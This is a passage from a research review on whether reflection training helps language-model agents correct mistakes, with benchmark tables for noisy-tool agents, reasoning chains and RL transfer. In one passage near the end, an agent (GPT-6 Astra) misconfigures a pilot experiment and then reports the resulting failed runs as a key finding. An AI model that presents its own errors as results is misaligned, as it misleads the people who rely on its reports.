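Plain pass/fail feedback can mislead an agent too. *Honest Lying* (2026) reports that *Reflexion* systematically misdiagnoses failures when its only feedback is that a multi-step task failed. An agent that wrongly notes that an approach never works may not try it again. Agents can misjudge their answers even with detailed feedback. In *Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026), agents saw concrete feedback, then judged whether their answer was correct. They were underconfident more than 44% of the time in multi-turn tasks, and RL that rewarded only the outcome barely improved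 their judgement.

### Training with noise but without reflection

An agent might learn to cope with bad tools by practising with them. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with NoisyAgent, an RL method that rewards only the outcome. Training begins without noise. Whenever the agent's success rate with noise comes within 5 points of its rate without it, the noise becomes harder to handle and affects more of the attempts, up to half. NoisyAgent compares noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts at the same task, so it doesn't penalise the agent for being given a broken server.

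These are averages for Qwen3-8B over the six areas of τ²-Bench and VitaBench, calculated from the published scores:

| Training | Tested without noise | Tested with noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| RL without noise | 28.6% | 22.1% |
| RL with some noise | 29.9% | 25.9% |

With noise at test time, ordinary RL accounts for 7.2 of the 11 points gained, and training with noise adds the other 3.8. The added benefit of training with noise shrinks to 1.3 points when the test has no noise.

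Adding noise to every training attempt removed most of the benefit. The agent that Chen and colleagues trained this way scored 13.25% on noisy food-delivery tasks, compared with 11.75% for the untrained agent, 16.00% for RL without noise, and 21.50% for the mixed version. The agent seems to need some reliable feedback to learn the task before it can learn to handle unreliable feedback.

NoisyAgent learned, in part, to act once it had the information it needed. In noisy retail conversations, it solved 23 tasks that the untrained model failed. In 78% of these, the untrained model had gathered all the necessary information but never took the action that would complete the task. For example, after a customer confirmed the return of a keyboard and a mouse, it began recommending desk lamps instead of processing the return.

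RL also seems to prepare agents for surprises better than imitation (SFT) does. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) changed tools to redirect the agent elsewhere. RL-trained agents kept exploring, scoring above 0.86 on the paper's measure of exploration after a failure, while SFT-trained agents' scores fell to near zero. A reflection method for noisy tools therefore has to beat plain RL, and preferably RL with noise.

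### How Agent-Reflex learns to recover

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine noise with reflection in three stages. They mine recovery rules, fine-tune a model on successful recoveries, and then use the rules to guide reinforcement learning.

#### Mining the rules

The practice environments imitate 557 popular services from Smithery, a public registry of tools for AI agents. Each has a database, working tools and 60 tasks whose results a program can check. To find realistic errors, Dong and colleagues ran agents on nine public benchmarks and collected 24,510 error messages, which they sorted into eight families. Unavailable servers caused about a third of the errors. The next most common causes were refused permissions, timeouts, missing records and invalid inputs.

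A program then replaced each tool result in the practice environments with an error 20% of the time. At that rate, an agent making ten calls has an 89% chance of getting at least one error. Nine models, ranging from 4 billion to 284 billion parameters, attempted the tasks. Another model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, found where the failures began and wrote 1,170 rules, each for a particular environment.

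One rule for a hotel-booking service is to keep track of the search session, check that a rate belongs to the chosen hotel, and read the booking record afterwards. Under the same rule, a payment link means the booking has started, not that the customer has paid. Much of this is ordinary care with records, which is useful whether or not a server has failed.

#### Fine-tuning on verified recoveries

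Qwen3-8B then trains with the rules in three ways. It continues a failed attempt from the first mistake, restarts the task with the relevant rule in its prompt, or continues after a simulated user points out the problem. The simulated user sometimes gives bad advice, so that the model doesn't learn to follow every correction.

Only attempts that pass the environment's check become training data, and Dong and colleagues remove the rule from the prompt before SFT. Including ordinary successes, the model trains on 54,000 of its own attempts. To let the model continue from a mistake, the program restores the environment to its state before the mistaken step. This reset would be missing in real use, where a live booking system, for example, won't undo a wrong reservation so that the agent can try again.

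#### Guiding RL token by token

The RL stage uses 2,500 other tasks, with eight attempts at each, two of them with injected errors. As in GRPO, every token in an attempt gets the same credit or blame, so Dong and colleagues add a finer signal. After an attempt, the same model scores each token again with the relevant rule in its prompt. For each token,

shift = log P(token | rule, history) − log P(token | history)

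weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × shift)),

where β is a constant that sets how sharply the weight responds. Suppose that β is 1 and that a token which begins a check of the booking record had a probability of 20% without the rule and 60% with it. Its weight is 0.75. A token whose probability fell from 60% to 20% would get 0.25. Training raises the probability of tokens in proportion to these weights, alongside the usual push from success or failure, so actions that the rule favours gain more.

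The finished agent never sees the rules. As with SimuAgent and Experiential Reinforcement Learning, anything that carries over does so through a better policy.

### Results on five tool-use benchmarks

All the agents below are built on Qwen3-8B. Agent-World and EnvScaler use large collections of synthetic environments to train agents, but without this kind of reflection training. BFCL V4 is a newer version of the function-calling benchmark, and ACEBench and ToolSandbox test tool use over several steps.

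| Agent | VitaBench | τ²-Bench | BFCL V4 | ACEBench | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.4 | 26.2 | 40.4 | 54.0 | 69.1 | 40.2 |
| ExpeL | 7.3 | 33.6 | 41.7 | 44.0 | 63.0 | 37.9 |
| Agent-R | 7.3 | 30.6 | 38.7 | 50.0 | 73.7 | 40.1 |
| NoisyAgent | 15.3 | 42.8 | 35.6 | 52.0 | 71.5 | 43.4 |
| Reflexion | 6.8 | 34.5 | 42.7 | 64.0 | 75.4 | 44.7 |
| EnvScaler | 15.8 | 37.9 | 47.6 | 72.5 | 80.5 | 50.9 |
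| Agent-World | 14.5 | 54.6 | 51.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 | 53.6 |
| Agent-Reflex | 17.5 | 62.1 | 52.9 | 78.0 | 82.5 | 58.6 |

Two established reflection methods gave no overall gain here. ExpeL, which retrieves lessons and similar past attempts at test time, scored 2.3 points below the untrained model. *ExpeL* (2023) reported an easier transfer test, from HotpotQA to the fact-checking benchmark FEVER, in which the agent searched Wikipedia the same way on both. GPT-4 rewrote the HotpotQA lessons for FEVER, and the agent then scored 70%, or 65% if GPT-4 saw no examples of the new task.

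Agent-R, which trains on mistakes and recoveries, finished 0.1 points below the untrained model. Dong and colleagues had to rebuild it because neither a model of this size nor the training data had been released, and a weak reconstruction could partly explain the result. Agent-R had also left mathematics and science scores almost unchanged in the earlier experiments with Agentic Critical Training. Reflexion gained 4.5 points on average, mostly on ACEBench, τ²-Bench and ToolSandbox, but lost 4.6 on VitaBench's long tasks. Dong and colleagues argue that the model that made the mistake also writes the critique, and that nothing in the record contradicts it when a tool returns plausible but false data.

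Agent-Reflex gained 18.4 points over the untrained model and led Agent-World by 5. On τ²-Bench, it beat Agent-World by 21 points in telecom and 6 in airline service but trailed by 4.4 in retail, so telecom accounts for nearly all of its lead on that benchmark. Allard and colleagues found that written rules didn't help on these same telecom conversations. The ACEBench scores are consistent with a set of only about 50 tasks, which would make the 6-point lead there a difference of three tasks.

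The 5-point lead also doesn't isolate the effect of reflection, because Agent-Reflex and Agent-World differ in their environments, tasks and training data. EnvScaler is a somewhat closer comparison because it supplies Agent-Reflex's RL tasks, but Agent-Reflex also trains on 54,000 attempts from its own environments.

### What each part contributes under noise

Dong and colleagues also ran AgentNoiseBench. The "share kept" column, calculated from their scores, is the fraction of its ordinary τ²-Bench score that an agent kept under tool noise. The next two columns average the results with tool noise and user noise.

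| Agent | τ²-Bench, no noise | τ²-Bench, tool noise | Share kept | τ²-Bench, noisy average | VitaBench, noisy average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-R | 30.6 | 14.5 | 47% | 20.0 | 2.4 | 11.2 |
| Untrained | 26.2 | 14.1 | 54% | 20.2 | 4.4 | 12.3 |
| Reflexion | 34.5 | 17.2 | 50% | 23.3 | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| EnvScaler | 37.9 | 20.8 | 55% | 27.1 | 9.3 | 18.2 |
| NoisyAgent | 42.8 | – | – | 37.6 | 14.2 | 25.9 |
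| Agent-Reflex | 62.1 | 38.4 | 62% | 45.9 | 12.3 | 29.1 |

Agent-Reflex is far ahead on τ²-Bench, but its score still fell by 23.7 points with tool noise, partly because the noisy test is scored more strictly. With noise, it kept 62% of its ordinary score, only slightly more than EnvScaler or the untrained model and less than the 75% that GPT-5.2 kept. Most of its success under noise therefore comes from being better at the tasks in general.

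The results for 13 separate kinds of noise give stronger evidence that Agent-Reflex learned something about unreliable feedback. It led on all 13, and its lead over both EnvScaler and the untrained model was statistically clear on three: misleading tool data, incomplete tool data and overloaded user requests. The errors injected in training were all explicit, such as a timeout or a refused permission, so better handling of faulty data that looks valid is transfer to another kind of fault. This may be because so many of the rules advise checking records.

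The ablation removes one part at a time:

| Version | τ²-Bench, noisy average | VitaBench, noisy average |
|---|---|---|
| Full Agent-Reflex | 45.9 | 12.3 |
| No recoveries from the point of a mistake | 41.3 | 8.9 |
| No restarts with a rule | 42.4 | 10.2 |
| No user corrections | 43.0 | 10.9 |
| No token-level guidance | 43.7 | 9.5 |
| Guidance without the weights | 44.5 | 10.4 |

Every part helped, and practice in continuing from a mistake helped most. But the largest loss from removing a part on τ²-Bench was 4.6 points, less than a fifth of the 25.7 points gained over the untrained model. The table doesn't include a model trained without any of the reflection parts, using SFT on ordinary successes in the same environments and then RL with noise. That comparison would show how much of the gain requires reflection.

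A fairer comparison covers only the RL stage. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 100 steps on the same tasks with six methods. The rule-guided method did better than GRPO and NoisyAgent's method on BFCL V4, τ²-Bench and the noisy tests. It also beat SEED, which uses the same kind of token-level guidance but takes its hints from the model's own attempts, so the content of the rules seems to matter.

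#### NoisyAgent's lead on VitaBench

NoisyAgent, which doesn't use reflection, scored higher than Agent-Reflex on the noisy VitaBench tasks, 14.2 against 12.3. However, Chen and colleagues, who reported these scores, gave NoisyAgent an advantage by training it on tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, while Agent-Reflex was trained on neither.

The two groups' tests also weren't equally hard. The untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 7.0 on noisy VitaBench tasks in NoisyAgent's evaluation and 4.4 in Agent-Reflex's. From those starting points, NoisyAgent gained 7.2 points and Agent-Reflex 7.9, so the ranking on VitaBench is weak evidence of which method is better. The difference is clearer on τ²-Bench, where NoisyAgent gained 14.9 points and Agent-Reflex gained 25.7.

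### Contamination and the distance of transfer

The injected errors came from nine public benchmarks, so test material could have reached the training data. One of the nine was τ³-Bench, the successor to τ²-Bench, and its developers publish both in the same code repository. Dong and colleagues used the nine benchmarks only to learn what real errors look like and did not train on any of their tasks. They also separated training and test environments by family, looked for near-copies of benchmark instructions and tool descriptions, and kept reference answers out of every prompt.

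Leaked answers are therefore unlikely. The agent may still have seen error messages worded like those in τ²-Bench, and the paper doesn't report how many errors came from each source. Familiar wording is a poor explanation for the rise in the telecom score from 18.0% to 71.9%. The overlap in simulated users may matter more. GPT-4.1 played the user in the correction exercises, following τ²-Bench's own set-up, so the agent practised with the kind of simulated customer it would meet in the test.

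Dong and colleagues describe AgentNoiseBench as out of distribution because its noise comes from a different source and program than the training noise. This description is fair for misleading data but less so for server failures, which both programs produce.

The tests use new tools for the same kind of task as the training. In both, the agent reads a request, calls tools in a standard format, keeps track of records and changes a database. One training environment is a hotel-booking service, and VitaBench includes travel. In BFCL V4, the gains came from longer tasks such as web search, where the score rose from 7.0% to 44.5%, while scores on a set of simple single calls fell from 90.2% to 88.8%. The results show transfer to new benchmarks within one domain, across a wider range of tools than in most of the other experiments. None of the tests covers mathematics, science or writing, where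 the agent could not check its work by rereading a booking record.

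## Reflection with no outside check: long reasoning chains and open-ended tasks

Without a database or unit tests, a model often has only its own text to check its work against. Reasoning models are the most widely used example of reflection trained for this setting. Developers train them to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, usually with RL on problems with checkable answers, or by having them imitate another model's chains. The chains contain many remarks such as "Wait, let me double-check." Answers are checked externally only during training, so a model in use has to catch its own mistakes.

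If this training taught a general self-correction skill, the later parts of a reasoning chain should turn many wrong answers into right ones, and reasoning models should be better than other models at revising work that has no answer key. Experiments from 2025 tested both predictions.

### Finding the first answer in a chain

*ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical reasoning chain. A model has to calculate what a woman earns each day from her ducks, which lay 16 eggs a day, if she uses seven and sells the rest for $2 each. The model gets $18, says it will double-check and gets $18 again, then redoes the calculation using algebra and gets $18 a third time.

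In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often such checking changes anything. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, which ranged from 7 to 685 billion parameters and included DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B. The problems came from five mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500 and two years of the AIME, a hard American high-school competition.

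Kang and colleagues used a separate language model to mark every line in each chain that stated a possible answer. They counted everything after the first such line as reflection. A program then marked each answer right or wrong, which showed whether a reflection had confirmed the previous answer, corrected it, or changed it from right to wrong. People reviewed 426 of the extracted answers and accepted 94%.

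More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. The share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure understates how well the models correct errors, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. For example, a model might get 80 of 100 problems right at first, confirm each of those answers five times, and fix each of the 20 wrong answers with one reflection. It would correct every error, yet only 20 of its 420 reflections, or under 5%, would be corrections. A better measure counts only reflections on wrong answers. In the models that Kang and colleagues trained, 4% to 6% of these reflections led directly to a right answer.

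They also trained a small model to detect the first answer and cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning short at that point. The table compares the results with those of full chains. The fourth column, calculated from the scores, gives the share of errors that disappeared when the model continued reasoning.

| Benchmark | Stopped at first answer | Full chain | Errors removed | Tokens saved by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
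| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% | 28.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% | 23.2% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% | 36.5% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% | 49.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% | 28.4% |

Kang and colleagues describe the benefit of reflection as limited, but on MATH-500 the full chain removed more than half of the remaining errors. The small detector may have stopped some chains before they contained a real answer, which would exaggerate the benefit. Still, reflection raised scores on all five benchmarks, whereas prompted revision lowered them in the 2023 experiments. Reasoning models can correct themselves in mathematics to some extent, but doing so takes many tokens.

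### Two ways of counting reflection

Kang and colleagues found that models reflect more on easier problems. On MATH-500, the first answer appears early in the reasoning chain and is revisited several times, while on the harder AIME problems it appears late and fewer answers follow. The researchers conclude that the models don't match their checking to the difficulty of the problem.

Yan and colleagues report the opposite. They split a chain into paragraphs and count a paragraph as reflection if it contains a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". By this measure, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains spent 23.2% of its reasoning tokens on reflection in GSM8K's grade-school problems and 35.9% in MATH-500. They note that harder questions usually trigger more reflection.

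Different definitions of reflection probably explain the disagreement. On a hard problem, a model may recheck several intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Yan and colleagues count those checks as reflection, while Kang and colleagues count them as part of producing the first answer. If a model catches a sign error halfway through, Kang and colleagues therefore treat the correction as part of a good first attempt.

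So their main result covers only the rechecking of finished answers. It doesn't show how much checking along the way contributes, and some of the improvement they measure in first answers could come from better reflection before those answers were finished.

### What training on more reflection improved

Kang and colleagues also tested whether training a model on more reflection makes it better at correcting its answers. They took correct reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut copies of each chain after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then had the model that wrote the chain finish each copy.

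This produced six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Chains with more reflection are longer, so the set with six answers per chain covered 3,405 problems, while the set with one answer per chain covered 6,754. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were then trained on each set with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The models trained on six answers per chain scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on one, despite seeing about half as many problems. Almost all of the gain was in the first answer. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in two published reasoning models, which they compared before and after RL:

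| Change in training | Gain in first-answer accuracy | Gain from later reflection |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on chains with six answers instead of one | 3.75 points | 0.3 points |
| RL, 7-billion-parameter model | 7.7 points | 0.1 points |
| RL, 32-billion-parameter model | 4.6 points | 0.3 points |

The extra reflection in the training data led the models to write 5,636 more tokens per problem after the first answer, for a gain of 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that reasoning chains that derive the answer repeatedly expose the model to several ways of solving a problem, and that this variety improves its first attempts. Training on several short solutions to each problem, without reflection, would test that idea.

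Chains like these mostly confirm right answers, so they may be poor material for learning to fix wrong ones. To deal with this, Kang and colleagues found about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written one chain with a correction and another with only confirmations. They then varied the share of problems represented by the chain with a correction:

| Chains with a correction | Llama accuracy | Llama, wrong answer fixed by next reflection | Qwen accuracy | Qwen, wrong answer fixed by next reflection |
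|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9% | 5.0% | 44.1% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 27.3% | 5.8% | 43.1% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 26.6% | 5.3% | 44.1% | 3.6% |

Training on more corrections didn't make either model better at correcting. Even a chain with a correction may contain many confirmations, so the models may still have had too few corrections to learn from. But the result agrees with Kumar and colleagues, who also got poor results from SFT on corrected answers.

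The RL results arise because ordinary RL rewards a right final answer, and the most direct way to earn that reward is to get the answer right the first time rather than learn to correct mistakes. SCoRe's two stages address this problem.

Training on long chains improves the policy much more than the skill of reflecting. Kang and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics, so their results don't show whether the policy also improves in other subjects.

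### A task with rules but no answer key

A mathematics problem has one right answer, which a model can try to reach again by another route. Many other tasks have strict requirements but countless acceptable results. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested models on one such task, writing items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5.

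A valid new item must have a tempting wrong answer and only one right answer. It must also be clear, use only simple mathematics, and not copy or lightly vary a published item from the test. In one version of the task, the models invented four items. In the other, they looked for four existing trick questions that had not appeared in any version of the test.

Five of the eight models were reasoning models: o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, and DeepSeek's reasoning model. The other three were GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model went through eight sessions, which ran as follows:

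1. The model writes four items.
2. Three language models judge each item, and an objection from any one of them is enough to reject it.
3. The model explains why the rejected items failed and writes advice for itself in three forms: an explanation, a set of keywords, and step-by-step instructions.
4. The model replaces the rejected items in four separate attempts, one with each form of advice and one with no advice at all.

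The table shows the share of valid items before and after the second attempt, averaged over all four kinds of attempt. The last column shows the result expected if rejected items succeeded on the second attempt at the original rate.

| Version of the task | First attempt | After second attempt | Expected from fresh chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing items | 17.2% | 28.1% | 31% |
| Finding existing questions | 28.9% | 60.2% | 49% |
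| Both | 23.0% | 44.1% | 41% |

Most of the increase from 23% to 44% could come from simply having a second attempt. The expected figures are slightly too high, because rejected items come disproportionately from sessions where the model was doing badly. When models had to invent items, there is no sign that second attempts beat fresh ones. Second attempts compared better with fresh ones when models were looking for existing questions, perhaps because a rejection there rules out one candidate from a limited stock.

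The judges also picked out the items to replace, which gave the models more help than they would have in ordinary use. With this outside pass/fail signal, the score could not fall.

The exact pass rates are only as reliable as the judges. Their agreement with human reviewers was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, about the same as between two human reviewers before they discussed their differences. The pass rates also depend on a strict rule that lets any one judge reject an item. If each of the three judges independently rejected one good item in ten, 27% of good items would fail.

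### Why a plain retry is the right control

The attempt with no advice tests whether the critique helps. It has the same starting items, rejections and number of tries as the other three, so any difference in results should come from what the model wrote to itself. Comparing a second attempt only with the first would also count luck as a benefit of reflection, and luck matters most on tasks where a model succeeds some of the time.

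Weatherhead and colleagues published the number of failures for each kind of second attempt. The judges rejected 197 items in the first round. Assuming that each of them had one second attempt of each kind, the results were roughly as follows:

| Second attempt | Items repaired, of 197 | Failures of the same kind as before |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 54 (27%) | 88.8% |
| Keywords | 51 (26%) | 83.6% |
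| Instructions | 47 (24%) | 84.7% |
| Explanation | 69 (35%) | 84.4% |

These counts imply an overall pass rate within about half a percentage point of the published 44.1%. Keywords and instructions did no better than a plain retry. The explanation repaired about 15 more items than a plain retry did, or roughly one extra item every four sessions. This advantage was statistically significant for all eight models combined, but not for six of them individually.

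So one form of critique may have helped a little. Comparing it only with the first attempt could not have shown this. Reflection also uses more tokens than a plain retry because the model has to write the critique. A stricter control would use those extra tokens for more plain retries.

Comparing reflection with plain retries can also strengthen the evidence for reflection. When Shinn and colleagues did this on HotpotQA, plain retries solved none of the failed questions.

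### The same mistake twice

The most quoted figure from Weatherhead and colleagues is that 85.4% of failed second attempts repeated the same kind of failure as before. Of all second attempts, by the same rough count, about 28% succeeded, 61% failed in the same way and 11% failed in a new way.

Some repetition would also occur by chance, because a few kinds of failure were very common, especially reusing or varying a published item. When Weatherhead and colleagues randomly shuffled the kinds of failure among comparable attempts, 74.7% still matched, about 11 percentage points below the models' actual repetition rate. The three forms of advice lowered the actual rate by only 4 to 5 points compared with a plain retry, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

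A critique can sound right and still fail. While looking for existing questions, o4-mini considered a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. It reasoned that the riddle was widely shared, wrongly concluded that it was not part of the test, and submitted it. After the rejection, it submitted the riddle again with the same justification. It mentioned the rule against copying in its reasoning but never compared the riddle with the published items.

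Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list those items when asked, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failure. A program that compared each draft with the list would have caught this failure and given the model structured feedback by naming the item the model had copied.

#### No advantage for reasoning models

Reasoning models had a particular reason to do well here, since their training had given them so much practice in checking. Averaging the published scores for each model gives this comparison:

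| Group | First attempt | After second attempt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 25.6% | 47.2% | 21.6 points |
| Three other models | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 points |

Reasoning models and other models made identical gains. Weatherhead and colleagues report a slight disadvantage for reasoning models, but the average gains they give, 3.6 and 11.1 points, don't match their scores for the individual models. Their conclusion that reasoning models had no advantage holds either way.

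The reasoning models' first attempts were 7 points better, as expected if their training had mainly improved their policy. But that difference could easily be chance, because it rests on 256 items in total. The groups also differ in other ways, including size, developer and training data. A cleaner test would compare the same model's performance on the task before and after reasoning training.

### A shared trigger for reflection

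Even if corrections are weak outside mathematics, the process that starts a reflection might be the same in every subject. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, looked for such a process inside the network. Each layer of a model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation, and they searched the activations for a pattern that comes before the word "wait".

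They collected the activations of tokens that came directly before a "wait", such as full stops. They also collected activations of the same tokens in places where no reflection followed within the next 100 tokens. Subtracting the second average from the first gave them a reflection direction, v. They then altered each activation h at one layer while the model was writing:

new h = h + α⟨h, v⟩v,

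where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h already points along v. With a small positive α, the model reflects more and writes longer chains. With a negative α, it reflects less.

The direction extracted from GPQA-Diamond's science questions was very similar to the one extracted from MATH-500. Zhu and colleagues then used the science direction on the mathematics problems. The table also shows the effect of a cruder method, which adds the word "wait" when the model is about to stop. Average chain lengths are in brackets.

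| MATH-500 score | Unchanged | With mathematics direction | With science direction | With "wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter model | 84.1% (4,755) | 87.4% (9,458) | 86.4% (7,781) | 85.5% (10,122) |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 92.7% (3,585) | 93.5% (8,959) | 93.0% (6,007) | 93.1% (7,111) |

The science direction carried over, but it added only 2.3 points in the smaller model and 0.3 in the larger, with reasoning chains about two thirds longer. The 0.3-point gain is no bigger than the usual variation between runs, and adding "wait" worked just as well. The headline gain of 12 points comes from using a mathematics direction on mathematics, in a model that had not been trained on long chains of reasoning.

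The similarity between the two directions may also have little to do with reflection training. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had no training on long chains. It reflected in only 0.6% of cases on MATH-500, but the rate rose to 18.6% when they gave it the start of the reasoning model's chain, up to the point where that model had written "wait". Its activations also differed between places that invited reflection and places that did not. Training on long chains seems to have made an existing behaviour much more frequent, so whatever science and mathematics share could have been present before that training.

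#### The link to uncertainty

Yan and colleagues extracted a similar direction from GSM8K. Adding a fixed amount of it at the start of each paragraph of reasoning let them reduce or increase reflection in other subjects too. The table shows how many points accuracy changed when they reduced reflection strongly and when they increased it moderately. The last three tests are sections of MMLU.

| Test | Llama 8B, less | Llama 8B, more | Qwen 14B, less | Qwen 14B, more | QwQ-32B, less | QwQ-32B, more |
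|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −1.75 | +0.16 | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| MATH-500 | −3.84 | +0.92 | −2.22 | +0.42 | −0.34 | +0.02 |
| Accounting | −6.4 | +0.8 | +0.7 | −0.2 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Computer science | −7.7 | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Formal logic | −1.6 | +0.6 | −0.8 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 |

A direction taken from grade-school arithmetic changed how long the models reasoned about accounting, which is good evidence that reflection has a common trigger in both domains. When the weakest model reflected less, it lost more accuracy in accounting and computer science than in mathematics. But more reflection raised accuracy by a full point in none of the 15 comparisons, although it lengthened the reasoning chains by 15% to 185%.

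Uncertainty may trigger reflection. Yan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer was right, using only how far the activations at the end of the reasoning pointed along the direction. The classifier scored 0.85 for Qwen 14B and 0.77 for Llama 8B, but only 0.56 for QwQ-32B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They also measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In Llama 8B, average entropy was 0.73 in steps just before a reflection and 0.60 in other steps. The entropy values in the two groups overlap a great deal. A hard passage could also raise both entropy and the chance of a reflection without one causing the other.

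None of this says much about how good the corrections are. A model can start checking at a sensible moment and still miss the error. Yan and colleagues split the MATH-500 questions by how often Llama 8B normally got them right, then reduced its reflection:

| Normal success rate | Questions | Accuracy with normal reflection | Accuracy with less reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 399 | 98.0% | 94.8% |
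| 50% to 80% | 41 | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| Below 50% | 60 | 12.5% | 12.3% |

On the hardest questions, the model did equally badly with and without the extra checking. Part of this pattern may come from how the questions were sorted by difficulty. If the same runs were used both to sort the questions and to calculate the normal scores, the easy questions would look a little too easy and the hard ones a little too hard, and both groups' scores would move towards the middle in a new set of runs.

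Both groups report the accuracy of the final answer, which combines corrected errors, right answers changed to wrong ones, and any benefit from writing more. Kang and colleagues' method for finding each answer in a chain could separate these effects. If increasing reflection made a model correct a larger share of its wrong answers in a subject other than the one the direction came from, that would be evidence that the quality of correction carries over as well as the trigger.

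### Current models on open-ended work

The best current models are far stronger than the ones in these experiments, which date from 2025 or earlier, but they still show some of the same weaknesses in work that has no answer key. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) gave leading models tasks from their workplace, the research group Epoch AI, and graded the results by the standards for its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement.

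In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful review should have caught this, because the missing answers were visible in the agent's own results. But either a weak model or a bad setting could have produced them, and no error message identified the cause.

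*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six newer models met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

These evaluations measure finished work and don't compare models with and without reflection training. To test whether trained self-critique carries over to such tasks, researchers could train a model to criticise its own code or mathematics and then have it critique and revise a research plan or an article. The control would be a second draft that the same model wrote without self-critique. People would grade the drafts without knowing which was which.

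Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from Epoch's set because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try.

More feedback doesn't always make up for weak judgement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye describe a test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments and measure the results, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but they achieved at most 15% of the published method's gains.

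## How far reinforcement learning transfers without reflection

Models trained with reflection have improved mostly on tasks close to their training, sometimes in code, and hardly at all in general knowledge. If ordinary reinforcement learning produces the same pattern, it is not evidence about reflection. "Without reflection" here means that training has no separate step in which the model reviews an attempt, though the model may still check its work as it reasons.

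### Eighteen released models

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 openly available RL-trained models with the same models before RL. They used 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes medical, legal and financial questions. They knew what each model was trained on, so they could sort the benchmarks into those inside and outside its training domain.

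Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points inside the training domain and fell by 3.19 points outside it. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 points on the knowledge benchmarks.

The results behind these averages vary widely. Only ten of the 18 models improved in their own domain, and six improved outside it. One 7-billion-parameter coding model went from 0.5% to 76.8% on MBPP, a set of beginner programming problems. Its starting score was so low that the scoring program probably couldn't read its answers, so much of the gain may be better formatting. Without this model and its 14-billion-parameter sibling, the average gain disappears, but the average change is still worse outside the training domain (−3.66 points) than inside it (−0.22 points).

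### The same model trained on three subjects

Released models also differ in size, data and training method. To remove these differences, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one small reasoning model with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. These are some of the scores:

| Benchmark | Before RL | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
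| GSM8K | 74.7% | 78.9% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| MATH-500 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| HumanEval | 65.2% | 68.9% | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| MBPP | 47.4% | 51.4% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 11.2% | 10.9% | 25.3% | 10.0% |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 63.6% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0% | 44.7% | 47.2% | 41.4% |

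The model trained on mathematics improved on six of the seven code benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmarks, the model trained on code lost 4.7 points on GSM8K and barely changed on MATH-500. Hu and colleagues conclude that training on either mathematics or code improves performance on the other, but their evidence that code helps with mathematics comes mainly from the released models.

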